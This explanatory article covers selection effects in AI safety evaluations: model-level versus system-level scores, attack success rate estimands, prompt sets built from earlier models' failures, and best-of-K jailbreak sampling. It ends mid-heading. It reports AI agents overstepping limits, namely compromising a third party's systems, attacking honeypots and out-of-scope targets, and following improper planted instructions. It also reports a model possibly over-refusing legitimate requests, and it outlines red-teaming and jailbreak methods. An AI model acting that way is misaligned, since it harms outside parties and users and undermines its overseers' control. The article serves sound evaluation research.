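# Selection effects in safety evaluations of AI models and deployed AI systems

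## What a model's score and a deployed system's score measure

A safety evaluation of an AI model tests how often the model, or a product built around it, does something its developer wants to prevent, such as giving instructions for a weapon. Developers, academic researchers and government institutes run these tests and usually report a rate, such as the share of attacks that succeeded or the share of replies that broke no rule. Each rate describes only the cases that somebody counted. Testers pick the prompts, a filter may stop some of them before they reach the model, a script may discard those that return an error, and reviewers may read only part of the output. When the chance that a case is counted depends on its outcome, or on something related to the outcome, the rate among the counted cases will usually differ from the rate among all cases. Statisticians call this a selection effect,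 or selection bias, and collecting more cases in the same way does not remove it.

The same product name can refer to both a trained language model and the service people use, which wraps the model in filters. A model-level score is a safety rate that testers measure on the model alone, with the provider's filters and other outside safeguards switched off. A system-level score is a safety rate that they measure on what a user of the deployed product receives, with all safeguards running. Both are percentages, often of the same kind of request, so readers easily confuse them.

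### From request to reply

In a typical deployed system the user's text goes first to an input filter, usually a classifier that looks for harmful requests. If the filter flags the text, the system stops there and the main model never receives it. Otherwise the model reads the request and writes a reply, which may be an answer or a polite no, since developers train models to decline certain requests. An output filter then checks the reply, and the user gets it only if this second check finds nothing wrong. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the whole path as a nested formula:

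Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

Here P is the prompt and LLM is the language model. Each filter returns its input unchanged if it looks safe, and otherwise returns nothing or a stock message. By their definition, an attack succeeds only if the prompt passes the inner filter, the model's output passes the outer one, and the final text is harmful in the way the attacker wanted. They say earlier studies of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) had tested only the language model, without the filters.

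A refusal is a reply in which the model itself declines. A block occurs when a filter outside the model stops a request before it reaches the model or an output before it reaches the user. Providers do not always use the words this way. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for software developers, the company's programming interface returns the code "refusal" when a classifier cuts off a reply, while a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text with no code. A tester who counts those codes is therefore counting blocks. On Microsoft's Azure service, a blocked prompt produces an error message and a blocked output produces a response labeled "content_filter", according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*.

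The formula also leaves out some of what real systems do. When Azure streams a reply, it sends segments as the model finishes them, so the user may have read the opening before the filter stops the rest. If the filter is down or too slow, Azure lets the request through unfiltered. Anthropic advises developers to retry a blocked request on a different Claude model, and the final answer then comes from a model other than the one named in the test. OpenAI lists offline detection and threat disruption as another layer alongside model refusals and system-level classifiers, and a score on single replies will largely miss that layer's effect.

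### Which score developers publish

The reported score is often the model-level one. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI released with the model, says the company ran its benchmark of difficult conversations without system-level safeguards to check the model's underlying behavior. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests the same way and warns that they measure only one layer of robustness. But earlier in the document, the scores for users under 18 come from tests with that age group's protections in place. The kind of score changes from one table to the next, and only a sentence above the table indicates this.

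OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It presents the figure as evidence about the model layer. Reading the remaining 8.5% as the share of such attacks that obtain harmful help from the deployed product would treat a model-level score as a system-level one. Some of those requests would have faced a classifier in the product, and some of the replies may have been harmless anyway.

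Anthropic partly marks the distinction with names. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, whereas organizations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version, 5.1, gives the standard safety test results for Mythos, which has more permissive safeguards and is unavailable to most users. The name alone does not identify which filters, if any, were running during a given test.

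*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) argues that the score of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, applies to its whole configuration, including the tools, control software, stopping rule and budget. A claim about the model alone would need a different experiment, such as one that runs several models in each software setup and several setups with each model.

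The model-level score and the filter's accuracy are not enough to compute the system-level score, because the filter and the model may block the same requests. A filter that catches 90% of harmful requests adds little if the model would have refused those requests anyway, so evaluators have to measure the overlap. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of an external filter, warns that good performance at classifying prompts does not establish how the filter changes the behavior of the complete system.

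### One log, four rates

The most common safety rate in this field is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals for which a judge decides that an attack obtained the harmful output. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule such as a search for certain words, or another model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) points out that the name is slightly misleading because the rate counts goals, not attempts, so a tester who tries fifty prompts for each of a hundred goals still divides by a hundred. Even if each goal gets one attempt and the judge makes no mistakes, "success rate" can mean several things.

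Take an invented log of 1,000 harmful requests to a deployed system.

| Stage | Requests |
|---|---|
| Sent by users | 1,000 |
| Blocked by the input filter | 400 |
| Reached the model | 600 |
| – refused by the model | 360 |
| – given a harmless answer | 60 |
| – given a harmful answer | 180 |
| Harmful answers blocked by the output filter | 120 |
| Harmful answers delivered to the user | 60 |

The harmless answers are replies that complied with the request but contained nothing dangerous, perhaps because they were vague or wrong. The output filter lets through all of these answers and all the refusals. An analyst can calculate four rates from this one log.

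| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs delivered, per request | 60 / 1,000 | 6% |
| Harmful outputs delivered, per request reaching the model | 60 / 600 | 10% |
| Harmful outputs generated, per request reaching the model | 180 / 600 | 30% |
| Harmful share of delivered answers (refusals left out) | 60 / 120 | 50% |

The system-level ASR is 6%. A provider whose records left out requests stopped before they reached the model would get 10%. A reviewer who set aside the refusals and read only the answers users received would get 50%, which is correct for those answers but a very poor guide to how often the system fails.

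The 30% is the easiest figure to misuse because it describes the model's behavior and so looks like a model-level score. A model-level test would switch off the input filter and send the model all 1,000 requests, but the log contains no model output for the 400 that the filter stopped. Those may have been the crudest requests, which the model would nearly always have refused, or skilful attacks that would have worked. The log alone can only set limits on the model-level score.

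People could confuse these numbers with a fifth, the "pass rate" that Xin and colleagues report, which is the share of harmful requests that neither filter detects. In the log it is 48%, because 480 of the 1,000 requests get through both filters, though most of those 480 end in a refusal.

### Estimates and estimands

These numbers are all correct, and which one to quote depends on the estimand, the quantity in a defined population that a reported rate is meant to estimate. The estimate is the figure calculated from the cases at hand. The 6% estimates how often harmful requests to this product end in harmful text on a user's screen, while the 30% estimates how often the model produces such text in response to requests that get past this filter.

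*Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) describes E9(R1), a 2019 international guideline for clinical trials under which investigators define an estimand by four attributes: the population, the treatment conditions, the variable and the summary measure. If we apply these attributes to the log, the 6% has all harmful requests as its population, the complete system as its condition, delivery of a harmful output as its variable and a simple share as its summary measure. The 30% differs in three of the four. Under the guideline, investigators should also list events after the start of treatment that affect how a measurement is interpreted or whether it exists at all. A block by the input filter is such an event for anyone studying the model, because the model never answers a blocked request. E9(R1) distinguishes these events from missing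 data, such as measurements lost when patients drop out of contact.

Chouldechova and colleagues base their account of attack success rates on the same comparison with medicine. They imagine researchers who test two jailbreak methods on one system and get success rates of 0.65 and 0.40. The first method had the higher rate in the test, but to call it the better method is to make a claim about attacks and goals outside the test, and that claim depends on the estimands. They then imagine a trial in which 65% of patients survive under a new treatment and 40% under the old one. If the first figure is survival after two years and the second is survival after three, nobody would accept the trial as evidence for the new treatment, however many patients took part, because more people are alive after two years than after three whatever the treatment. Chouldechova and colleagues find the equivalent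 mistake in published jailbreak studies. Comparing one product's 6% with another product's 30% would be another example.

To make the estimand precise, they borrow the idea of a threat model from computer security. Theirs has three parts. The first is a success criterion s, an ideal ruling on whether a response really counts as undesirable. The second is a distribution D of harmful goals, from which the test prompts should come. The third is a set of conditions, such as the attacker's resources and knowledge. For a single attempt without any special attack method, the estimand is then

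α = P[s(L(P); P) = 1], with P drawn from D,

which in words is the probability that system L gives a truly undesirable response to a goal drawn from D. The difference between the two kinds of score sits in the letter L. If L is the bare model, α is a model-level quantity. Replace it with the nested formula of filters and model, and α becomes a system-level quantity, with a different value even though the goals and the criterion have not moved.

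Comparing attack success rates therefore depends on two conditions. Conceptual coherence requires that the estimands be comparable, and measurement validity requires that each reported rate be a sound measurement of its estimand. The paper presents the two conditions as jointly sufficient and the first as necessary. It does not present the second as strictly necessary, presumably because two rates with the same error might still rank two systems correctly. Without checking the errors, though, there is no way to know whether the ranking is correct.

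A test's prompts can make it invalid. One paper examines a published benchmark of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, one of which asks for tips on using adult dating apps. The benchmark's makers had reported success rates above 0.80 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in its political activities category. By the paper's assessment, a compliant answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts in that category, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe. The judge can also make a test invalid, since the test uses a practical judge J in place of the ideal s.

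A comparison can be invalid even when both systems go through an identical procedure. If the developer of one system has trained it on the test prompts, the test no longer measures the same thing in both. A valid comparison can also use different prompts, as in a fair test of toxic speech in Canada, which needs separate English and French prompts under one shared definition. Chouldechova and colleagues are similarly wary of comparing rates across types of harm, because one list of prompts may be harder than another. They accept the comparison if both lists reflect the harmful requests that real users send. Their condition amounts to specifying a target population, which is the set of requests, with their frequencies, that a safety claim is meant to cover.

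In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a guide to statistical models for AI evaluation. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST did so partly because common benchmark practice conflates different measures of performance.

### How selection shifts a rate

Once the estimand is fixed, there is an exact expression for the error that selection causes. Let Y be 1 if the model's reply to a request is harmful and 0 if not, and let S be 1 if the request is among the cases counted and 0 if not. Then

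E[Y | S = 1] − E[Y] = Cov(Y, S) / P(S = 1).

The left side is the selection bias, which is the rate among counted cases minus the rate among all cases. The right side is the covariance of Y and S, which measures how much harmful replies and inclusion vary together, divided by the share of cases counted. If harmful cases are more likely than others to be counted, the covariance is positive and the rate is too high, while if they are less likely, the rate is too low.

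The proof starts from the average of Y among the counted cases, which is E[YS] / P(S = 1). Subtracting E[Y] and putting both terms over the same denominator gives the numerator E[YS] − E[Y]E[S], which is the covariance of Y and S.

The 600 requests that reached the model serve as a check. Their true rate of harmful replies is 30%. A reviewer who leaves out the refusals and the blocked outputs counts only the 120 delivered answers, so P(S = 1) is 0.2. Sixty requests are both harmful and counted, so E[YS] is 0.1, and the covariance is 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04. Dividing by 0.2 gives a bias of 0.2, so this reviewer reports 50%. A second reviewer leaves out only the 120 blocked outputs and counts the other 480 requests. The covariance is now 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.14, and dividing by 0.8 gives a bias of −0.175, so this reviewer reports 12.5%. Whether the reported rate is too high or too low depends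 on which replies the reviewer drops.

The bias is zero exactly when the covariance is zero. This happens when the count includes every case, when all cases have the same outcome, or when the harmful share is the same among counted and uncounted cases. In the log, the 30% would match the model-level rate for all 1,000 requests only if the model would also have given harmful answers to 30% of the 400 requests that the input filter blocked. Because the filter is designed to pick out dangerous requests, such a match would be a coincidence.

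Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrites the covariance to show what drives the size of the error. With f for the share of cases included, ρ for the correlation between inclusion and outcome, and σ for the standard deviation of the outcome,

bias = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

The formula holds however the sample was selected. Under random sampling, ρ is zero on average, and in any one sample from a population of N it is only about 1/√N in size. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review, restates the result and adds that, of the three factors, an analyst can control only ρ.

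In a large population, even a tiny ρ can make a huge sample no more accurate than a small random one. Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for stated intention to vote for Donald Trump in a 2016 survey. With that correlation, a sample of 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would have the same mean squared error as a random sample of about 400. This figure comes from setting the squared bias equal to σ²/n, the mean squared error of a random sample of size n, which gives n = f / ((1 − f)ρ²), or roughly 404. A provider that calculates a failure rate from millions of logged conversations runs the same risk if failed conversations are slightly less likely to be logged.

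The identity treats the recorded outcomes as correct, so it doesn't account for a judge's mistakes. The covariance also depends on the outcomes of the uncounted cases, which are usually unknown, so the identity explains a bias without giving the correction.

In epidemiology, selection bias has traditionally meant a distortion in the association between an exposure and a disease, as Kenah (2020) explains in *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias*. Here the term applies to a single rate, which is closer to its use in survey sampling. The epidemiological sense matters when comparing the safety of two systems, because the choice of system then corresponds to the exposure.

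### Truncation and censoring

Cases can be missing through censoring, where a case is counted but its outcome is unseen, or through truncation, where the case is not counted at all. In a survival study, a patient who moves away after two years is censored. The doctors know that this person took part and lived at least that long. People who died before they could enroll are truncated, and the study's records may contain no sign that they existed.

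Whether the 400 blocked requests are missing data depends on the estimand. They are complete cases for the system-level rate, because the log shows that the user received no harmful output, but they are censored for the model-level rate. If the provider's records start at the model, they omit the blocked requests entirely and are therefore truncated. An analyst with those records could still calculate the 10%, the 30% and the 50%, but not the 6%, because the records would not show that there were originally 1,000 requests.

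The way an evaluation script handles blocked requests can change the score. Microsoft returns an error for a blocked prompt, so a script that skips failed calls will drop that case from its data. Anthropic returns a block as a successful response and warns developers that monitoring error rates will not detect it. The case then stays in the count, but a script that reads only the text may grade a cut-off fragment as a harmless answer.

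Whether data are censored or truncated determines which corrections are possible. *Regression Analysis with Response-biased Sampling* (2014) mentions a statistical technique, the partial rank method, that works on censored data but cannot be applied to truncated data. For example, an analyst estimating a harm rate with 400 censored cases can calculate what the rate would be if all of them had ended badly, or if none had. The analyst can't do this with truncated cases because the number of missing cases is unknown.

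## Test prompts chosen because earlier models failed on them

Developers often build safety tests from requests that an earlier model handled badly, since those are the failures they most want to fix. The choice of prompts then depends on how the earlier model responded, so comparing that model with its successor on the same prompts favors the successor.

Part of the advantage comes from regression to the mean. Cases picked for an extreme first result usually come out less extreme the second time, since some of the first result was luck. Pupils with the worst marks in one exam tend to do a little better in the next, even if nobody has taught them anything in between. Chance also affects a language model's replies, because the model usually picks each word partly at random. The same model can therefore answer a dangerous request once and refuse it an hour later.

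### Two equal models on an unequal test

Suppose an old model and a new one each give harmful answers to 4% of a pool of 10,000 harmful prompts. Testers run the old model once and keep the 400 prompts on which it failed. They then run both models on those 400. The old model fails on 240 of them (60%) and the new one on 100 (25%). The new model would seem to have cut failures by more than half, although the two fail equally often over the whole pool.

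These invented numbers would fit two models that each have about 667 weak spots, meaning prompts on which the model fails 60% of the time, and that never fail on other prompts. Each model would then fail on about 400 prompts, which is the 4%. Every prompt that the old model failed is one of its weak spots, so it fails on 60% of them in the rerun. If the two models share 278 weak spots, about 42% of the test prompts are also weak spots for the new model, and it fails on 60% of those, or 25% of the test.

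The old model's failure rate dropped from 100% on the first run to 60% on the second because of regression to the mean. A tester can remove this effect by comparing the new model's 25% with the old model's second run instead of its recorded failures. Rerunning the old model doesn't remove the remaining gap between 60% and 25%, which exists because the test includes weak spots found only in the old model but none of the 389 found only in the new one. A new model with twice as many weak spots, still sharing 278 with the old one, would fail on 8% of the pool but still on 25% of the test.

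The covariance identity from the previous section gives the size of both errors. Let p be the old model's chance of failing on a given prompt and q the new model's. A prompt enters the test with probability p, so the expected failure rates on the test are

old model: E[p²] / E[p] = E[p] + Var(p) / E[p]

new model: E[pq] / E[p] = E[q] + Cov(p, q) / E[p].

In the example, these are 0.04 + 0.56 = 0.60 and 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. If failure chances vary equally across prompts for both models, the covariance cannot exceed the variance. So if the two models are equally safe overall, the one whose failures were used to choose the prompts will have an expected failure rate on them at least as high as the other's.

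The result reverses if the testers instead keep the 400 prompts that the new model failed. On the rerun, the new model fails 60% of them and the old model fails 25%.

They could also select prompts symmetrically by running both models on the pool and combining the two lists of failures, counting any shared prompt twice. Each model then fails on 240 entries from its own list and 100 from the other, which is 42.5% of the 800 entries. The models correctly look equal again, but the measured failure rate is still more than ten times the true 4%.

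Testing two models on the combined list of prompts each has failed can still mislead when one model is more erratic than the other. Suppose one model always fails on the same 400 prompts in a pool of 10,000, and another has a 4% chance of failing on any prompt. When both are retested on the combined list, the consistent model fails on all 400 of its own prompts and about 16 of the other model's, or 52% in all. The erratic model fails on about 16 from each set, or 4%. Testers can avoid this only by sampling the pool at random or by choosing prompts without regard to how either model answered.

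### How OpenAI chose the prompts for GPT-6 Astra

The GPT-6 Astra system card says that OpenAI built Production Benchmarks, its benchmark of difficult conversations, around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. The card warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic, and it offers earlier models' scores as a guide to relative performance. But choosing cases this way also distorts the comparison between old and new models, and the card does not warn about that.

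The size of the distortion depends on which models' failures went into the set, and OpenAI refers only to "existing models". OpenAI's earlier safety document *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes the benchmarks in the same words and gives scores for several older ChatGPT models. On gore, GPT-5.3 Instant gave acceptable replies 81.2% of the time, its successor GPT-5.5 Instant 60.4%, and the May update of GPT-5.5 Instant 79.7%. For sexual content, the three figures are 88.8%, 83.6% and 98.9%. If the prompts had come from the original GPT-5.5 Instant's failures, we would expect it to score below both its predecessor and its successor, as it does here. But a real lapse that OpenAI later fixed would produce the same pattern, and in the two categories of illicit behavior the scores rise with each version. Most of the scores are also above 80%, so the set must contain many prompts that the older models handle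 well, and any selection was mild compared with that in the card's jailbreak tests.

OpenAI assembled a fixed set of adversarial prompts for those tests. The prompts came from attacker models, including an automated red-teaming agent called GPT-Red, that were instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The table shows the share of attacks each model refused.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
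|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

According to the card, the low scores of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol were expected because the prompts were meant to break earlier models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* that the older models were the targets, while Astra gets to "move last". OpenAI's September 1 announcement quoted the cyber figures of 91.5% and 59% without saying where the prompts came from, and its *Safety overview* (2026) bases its claim of much greater robustness partly on "offline tests" without explaining how the company chose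 them.

The card gives a 95% confidence interval for each score, such as 53.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol on cyber prompts. The interval accounts for chance variation in which prompts the attackers produced, but not for the attackers having targeted only one of the two models.

As a safeguard, OpenAI took half the prompts in each category from a held-out attacker, whose prompts it had not used to train Astra. The table combines the two halves, but the combined score implies a minimum for the held-out half. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts overall, so even if it refused every prompt from the other attackers, it refused at least 83% of the held-out ones. For high-risk biology, the minimum is 94.6%. These minimums show that Astra has not merely memorized the style of the attackers it trained against.

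However, the held-out attacker doesn't make the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol fair. It guards against training on the test, which would inflate Astra's results. But according to the card, the whole set came from attackers instructed to break earlier GPT models, and that choice of target puts Sol at a disadvantage.

A second biology test in the card shows how much the choice of prompts affects the older model's score. It draws on held-out synthetic data, red-teaming and production data, and like the jailbreak test it scores the model's own replies. In its most severe category, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time and Astra 99.8%. On the severe biology jailbreaks, Sol did so 10.3% of the time and Astra 98.2%. Some of Sol's drop must come from the jailbreaks, since a skilled attack is harder to resist than an ordinary harmful request. Astra's score hardly changes, which could mean that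 its robustness training worked or that the attacks were shaped to fit another model. To find out which, testers would have to put the same effort into attacking Astra.

OpenAI's multiturn jailbreak test comes closer to that. Its attackers read each reply and adjust their strategy, so every model faces an attack shaped partly by its own behavior. Astra still does better than its predecessors, and OpenAI says these attackers were also held out and quite different from those used in training. This result is better evidence of progress than results on the fixed set, although Mowshowitz notes that Astra's worst-case score is still far from 100%.

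The security company Gray Swan tested both models on 1,810 curated attacks from its public competitions, which hide malicious instructions in the material an AI agent reads. The attacks date from April 2026 or earlier, before OpenAI released either model, so neither had an obvious advantage. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. This is a large improvement, but not the near-total reversal seen with the biology jailbreaks, which are a different kind of attack.

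*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) discusses two related problems in academic studies, subsampling and attack targets tuned to particular models. Subsampling means testing only some of a benchmark's prompts. If researchers pick 50 at random and the true success rate is near 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 14 percentage points either way, wide enough to hide most differences between models. If they pick the 50 that worked in a pilot run on one model, they also repeat the selection described above. A target is the text that an automated attack tries to make the model produce, often an opening such as "Sure, here's". An opening that matches one model's usual phrasing makes that model easier to attack, so a shared list of targets can make the attack stronger against some models than others.

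### Errors that users had already flagged

Some tests of factual accuracy also use prompts on which earlier models failed, and the documents allow a rough check on how much this selection matters. OpenAI reruns conversations that users of its prior models flagged as containing factual errors. It counts how often a model makes any error and how often it repeats the specific error that the user reported. A model that didn't generate the original conversation has an advantage on the second measure, because even the model that made the flagged error might not usually repeat it.

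OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on these flagged conversations and on two other prompt sets, one representative of fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations and one made up of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. If selection on failure had inflated the improvement, the new models should have improved most on the flagged set, but neither did. GPT-5.6 Sol cut factual error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets compared with GPT-5.5 Instant. GPT-5.6 Luna cut them by about 30% on the flagged and fact-heavy sets, and by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions.

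This suggests that the distortion was small in that comparison, possibly because the flagged errors came mostly from models older than GPT-5.5 Instant rather than from either side of the comparison.

### The test that followed the Hugging Face incident

The best-known alignment figure from Astra's launch comes from a test OpenAI built after the summer's Hugging Face incident, in which agents working on ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems. ExploitGym is an academic benchmark that asks AI models to turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks and rewards them for capturing a hidden string called a flag. For its test, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag, a honeypot, in the infrastructure around each task. A model can capture the second flag only by attacking something outside its assignment.

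OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0% of the time. Sol's figure is 56% in the announcement two days earlier, 55.4% in the system card and 59.6% in an appendix that uses a slightly updated version of the test. Astra's figure is 0% throughout, so it did better than Sol in every case.

By OpenAI's account, the company chose the problems for their difficulty, not because Sol had attacked a honeypot on them, so Sol's rate should not contain the error in the worked example. Difficulty could still affect the result indirectly, because a model that solves the assigned problem does not need a shortcut, and problems that older models failed might be easy for a newer one. But Astra solved only 1.3% of these problems and Sol 0.3%, so both models had nearly the same number of occasions to cheat, and the choice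 of problems explains almost none of the gap between them.

The selection was in the choice of what to test, since the scenario came from a kind of situation in which earlier models had failed. OpenAI also strengthened its alignment training after the incident, while Astra was still in development. It says it built no honeypot environments aimed at this test, although its training does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. It presents the result as evidence that what Astra learned from that training carried over to this situation. That is a reasonable reading, but the developer will have worked hardest on the ways of exceeding instructions that had already caused an incident, and a new model's unfamiliar failures will appear in other situations.

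In an example from the card, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be open by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for instance by contributing malicious code to a simulated open-source project. It went out of bounds in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how far this influenced its actions. The result helps put Astra's zero attacks on two planted services in context, but it can't explain the gap between Astra and Sol because there is no matching figure for Sol. According to the card, the absence of attacks on those two services is limited evidence about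 other tasks.

Mowshowitz has another explanation for the zero, that Astra probably recognized the honeypot as a trap. That would be a problem with the test even if OpenAI had drawn the scenario at random.

Another alignment test in the card may be closer to the worked example. It places an agent near a simulated message board full of improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of samples and Astra in none. OpenAI says it repeatedly revised this test to elicit the unwanted behavior. Revising a scenario until a model misbehaves is a form of selection on failure, applied to drafts of a test rather than to prompts. The card does not name the model used for these revisions, but if the designers tried their drafts on Sol, the 52% partly reflects how many times they were willing to revise the test.

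### Prompts that do not belong in the set

The examples so far used only prompts that a safe model should refuse. The 160 supposedly harmful prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues re-read include some that a model may answer without breaking any policy, and the test counts those answers as failures. The set's creators wrote ten prompts for each of 16 categories taken from the usage policies of large AI providers. They then measured a baseline, the share of prompts that a model answers on a single attempt with no jailbreak.

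The baseline ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B, and reached 80% to 94% in some categories, such as adult content.

By a rough calculation, harmless prompts could account for 20 of the 31 percentage points in Llama 2's success rate. Of the ten political prompts, two were clearly harmless and one was a clear violation. If two in ten were harmless across the whole set, and Llama 2 answered all of them, its success rate on the remaining prompts would be 11 / 80, or about 14%. Excluding borderline prompts as well could lower it further.

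Selecting prompts that an earlier model failed makes this problem much worse, because a sensible model will answer a harmless prompt nearly every time, and each answer is recorded as a failure. For example, suppose a pool of 10,000 prompts includes 200 harmless ones by mistake. If the old model gives harmful answers to 4% of the 9,800 harmful prompts and answers 90% of the harmless ones, a test built from its recorded failures will contain 392 real failures and 180 harmless prompts. The share of harmless prompts rises from 2% in the pool to 31% in the test.

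A new model can improve its score on such a test simply by refusing more. According to the Astra card, some of the higher jailbreak scores of GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the table, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. OpenAI also measures how often its models refuse harmless requests, which helps expose the problem. A more direct remedy is for people to reread the prompts after selection, when the set is small and the mistakes are concentrated in it.

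### What hard prompts can show

Developers have good reason to prefer difficult prompts, because differences between models are easier to detect when failures are common. OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks because its earlier standard tests had become relatively saturated, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that they had little room to improve. Under the usual statistical settings (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level), distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% takes about 47,000 prompts per model, compared with about 80 for distinguishing 40% from 20%.

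In the card's one larger-scale comparison, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept the earlier conversation fixed and had each model produce the next turn. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 times for Astra. A task qualified if it used a tool at least once and OpenAI could reconstruct the conversation and workspace. Neither condition refers to a model's misbehavior, so the comparison avoids selection on earlier failure. OpenAI had to simulate tool responses for more than 50,000 tasks, which few outside testers could afford.

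Prompts that earlier models failed on are useful for checking whether a developer has fixed known problems. If a jailbreak worked last year and the new model refuses it this year, that is useful to know regardless of how the model handles other prompts. Evaluators can also use a hard set to compare models that weren't used to select it. In the jailbreak table, the comparison on cyber prompts between Astra (91.5%) and GPT-6 Sol (79.8%) is more trustworthy than the one between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol (59%), because the attackers targeted neither Astra nor GPT-6 Sol.

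Hard prompts cannot show how many times safer a new model is than the model whose failures supplied the prompts. They may not even show whether the new model is safer or less safe in ordinary use. In OpenAI's simulated conversations about self-harm, which it also built around earlier failures, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable replies 90.1% of the time, down from 96.7% for the previous ChatGPT model, but a trial with real users found no increase in undesirable responses. The simulation may have caught a weakness too rare for the trial to detect, or it may have given heavy weight to conversations that rarely happen. OpenAI said it would investigate why the two results differed.

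Testers who have to reuse prompts that earlier models failed on can add a model from another developer as a control. OpenAI did this with a set of computer-use tasks that it had selected adversarially to elicit misbehavior. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 22.0% of them and Astra in 2.4%, while three Claude models from Anthropic ranged from 9.5% to 18.3%. If all five models were equally safe and the tasks merely reflected Sol's own weak spots, the Claude models would have done about as well as Astra, or better, since Astra probably shares more of those weak spots with Sol, its predecessor. They did clearly worse, so selection on Sol's failures alone cannot explain Astra's lower rate.

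## Counting the best of many attempts

Testers can select among a model's outputs as well as among prompts. Because a model's replies vary from run to run, a tester can send the same request many times and keep only the most harmful reply. The tester is then selecting directly on the outcome, how harmful the reply is. This produces a best-of-K rate, the share of goals for which at least one of K attempts succeeds. A one-shot rate allows only one attempt and one output per goal. Papers often call both rates the attack success rate.

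Taking the best of K changes the estimand. In the earlier notation, the one-shot estimand is P[s(L(P); P) = 1], while the best-of-K estimand is

P[max over k = 1, …, K of s(L(P)ₖ; P) = 1],

where L(P)ₖ is the k-th output for the same prompt. The goals, the system and the definition of harm are the same in both. A best-of-K rate can be a perfectly good estimate of its own estimand, and the trouble starts when somebody compares it with a one-shot rate.

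### How quickly the chances add up

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the other attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01 and the attacker makes K = 392 attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.99^392, or about 0.02, so the attack succeeds with probability of about 0.98. The evaluation will therefore almost always record a failure on this goal, even though the model resists 99% of attempts. With only 69 attempts, the attack has about a 50% chance of success.

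The formula covers one goal at a time. The best-of-K rate for a whole test is the formula's average over all the prompts, so two tests with the same one-shot rate can have different best-of-K rates. Suppose two sets of 100 prompts each have a one-shot rate of 10%. In the first set, the model always gives a harmful answer to ten prompts and never to the other 90. In the second, it has a 10% chance of giving a harmful answer to every prompt.

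| Attempts per prompt | Ten prompts always succeed, 90 never do | Every prompt succeeds 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 50 | 10% | 99.5% |

Retrying does not raise the success rate in the first set, because each prompt gives the same result on every attempt. In the second set, every prompt eventually succeeds. For a given one-shot rate, the best-of-K rate is highest when all prompts share the same chance of success and lowest when a few prompts account for all the successes.

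Rankings can therefore change with K. A third set in which every prompt succeeds 2% of the time has a one-shot rate a fifth as high as the first set's, but overtakes it on the sixth attempt. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, observed the same effect in practice with 159 harmful requests to GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. ADV-LLM was the stronger attack on a single attempt, but text augmentation had passed it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, text augmentation had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also reports that two attacks swapped places when the number and arrangement of attempts changed.

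### 392 outputs against one

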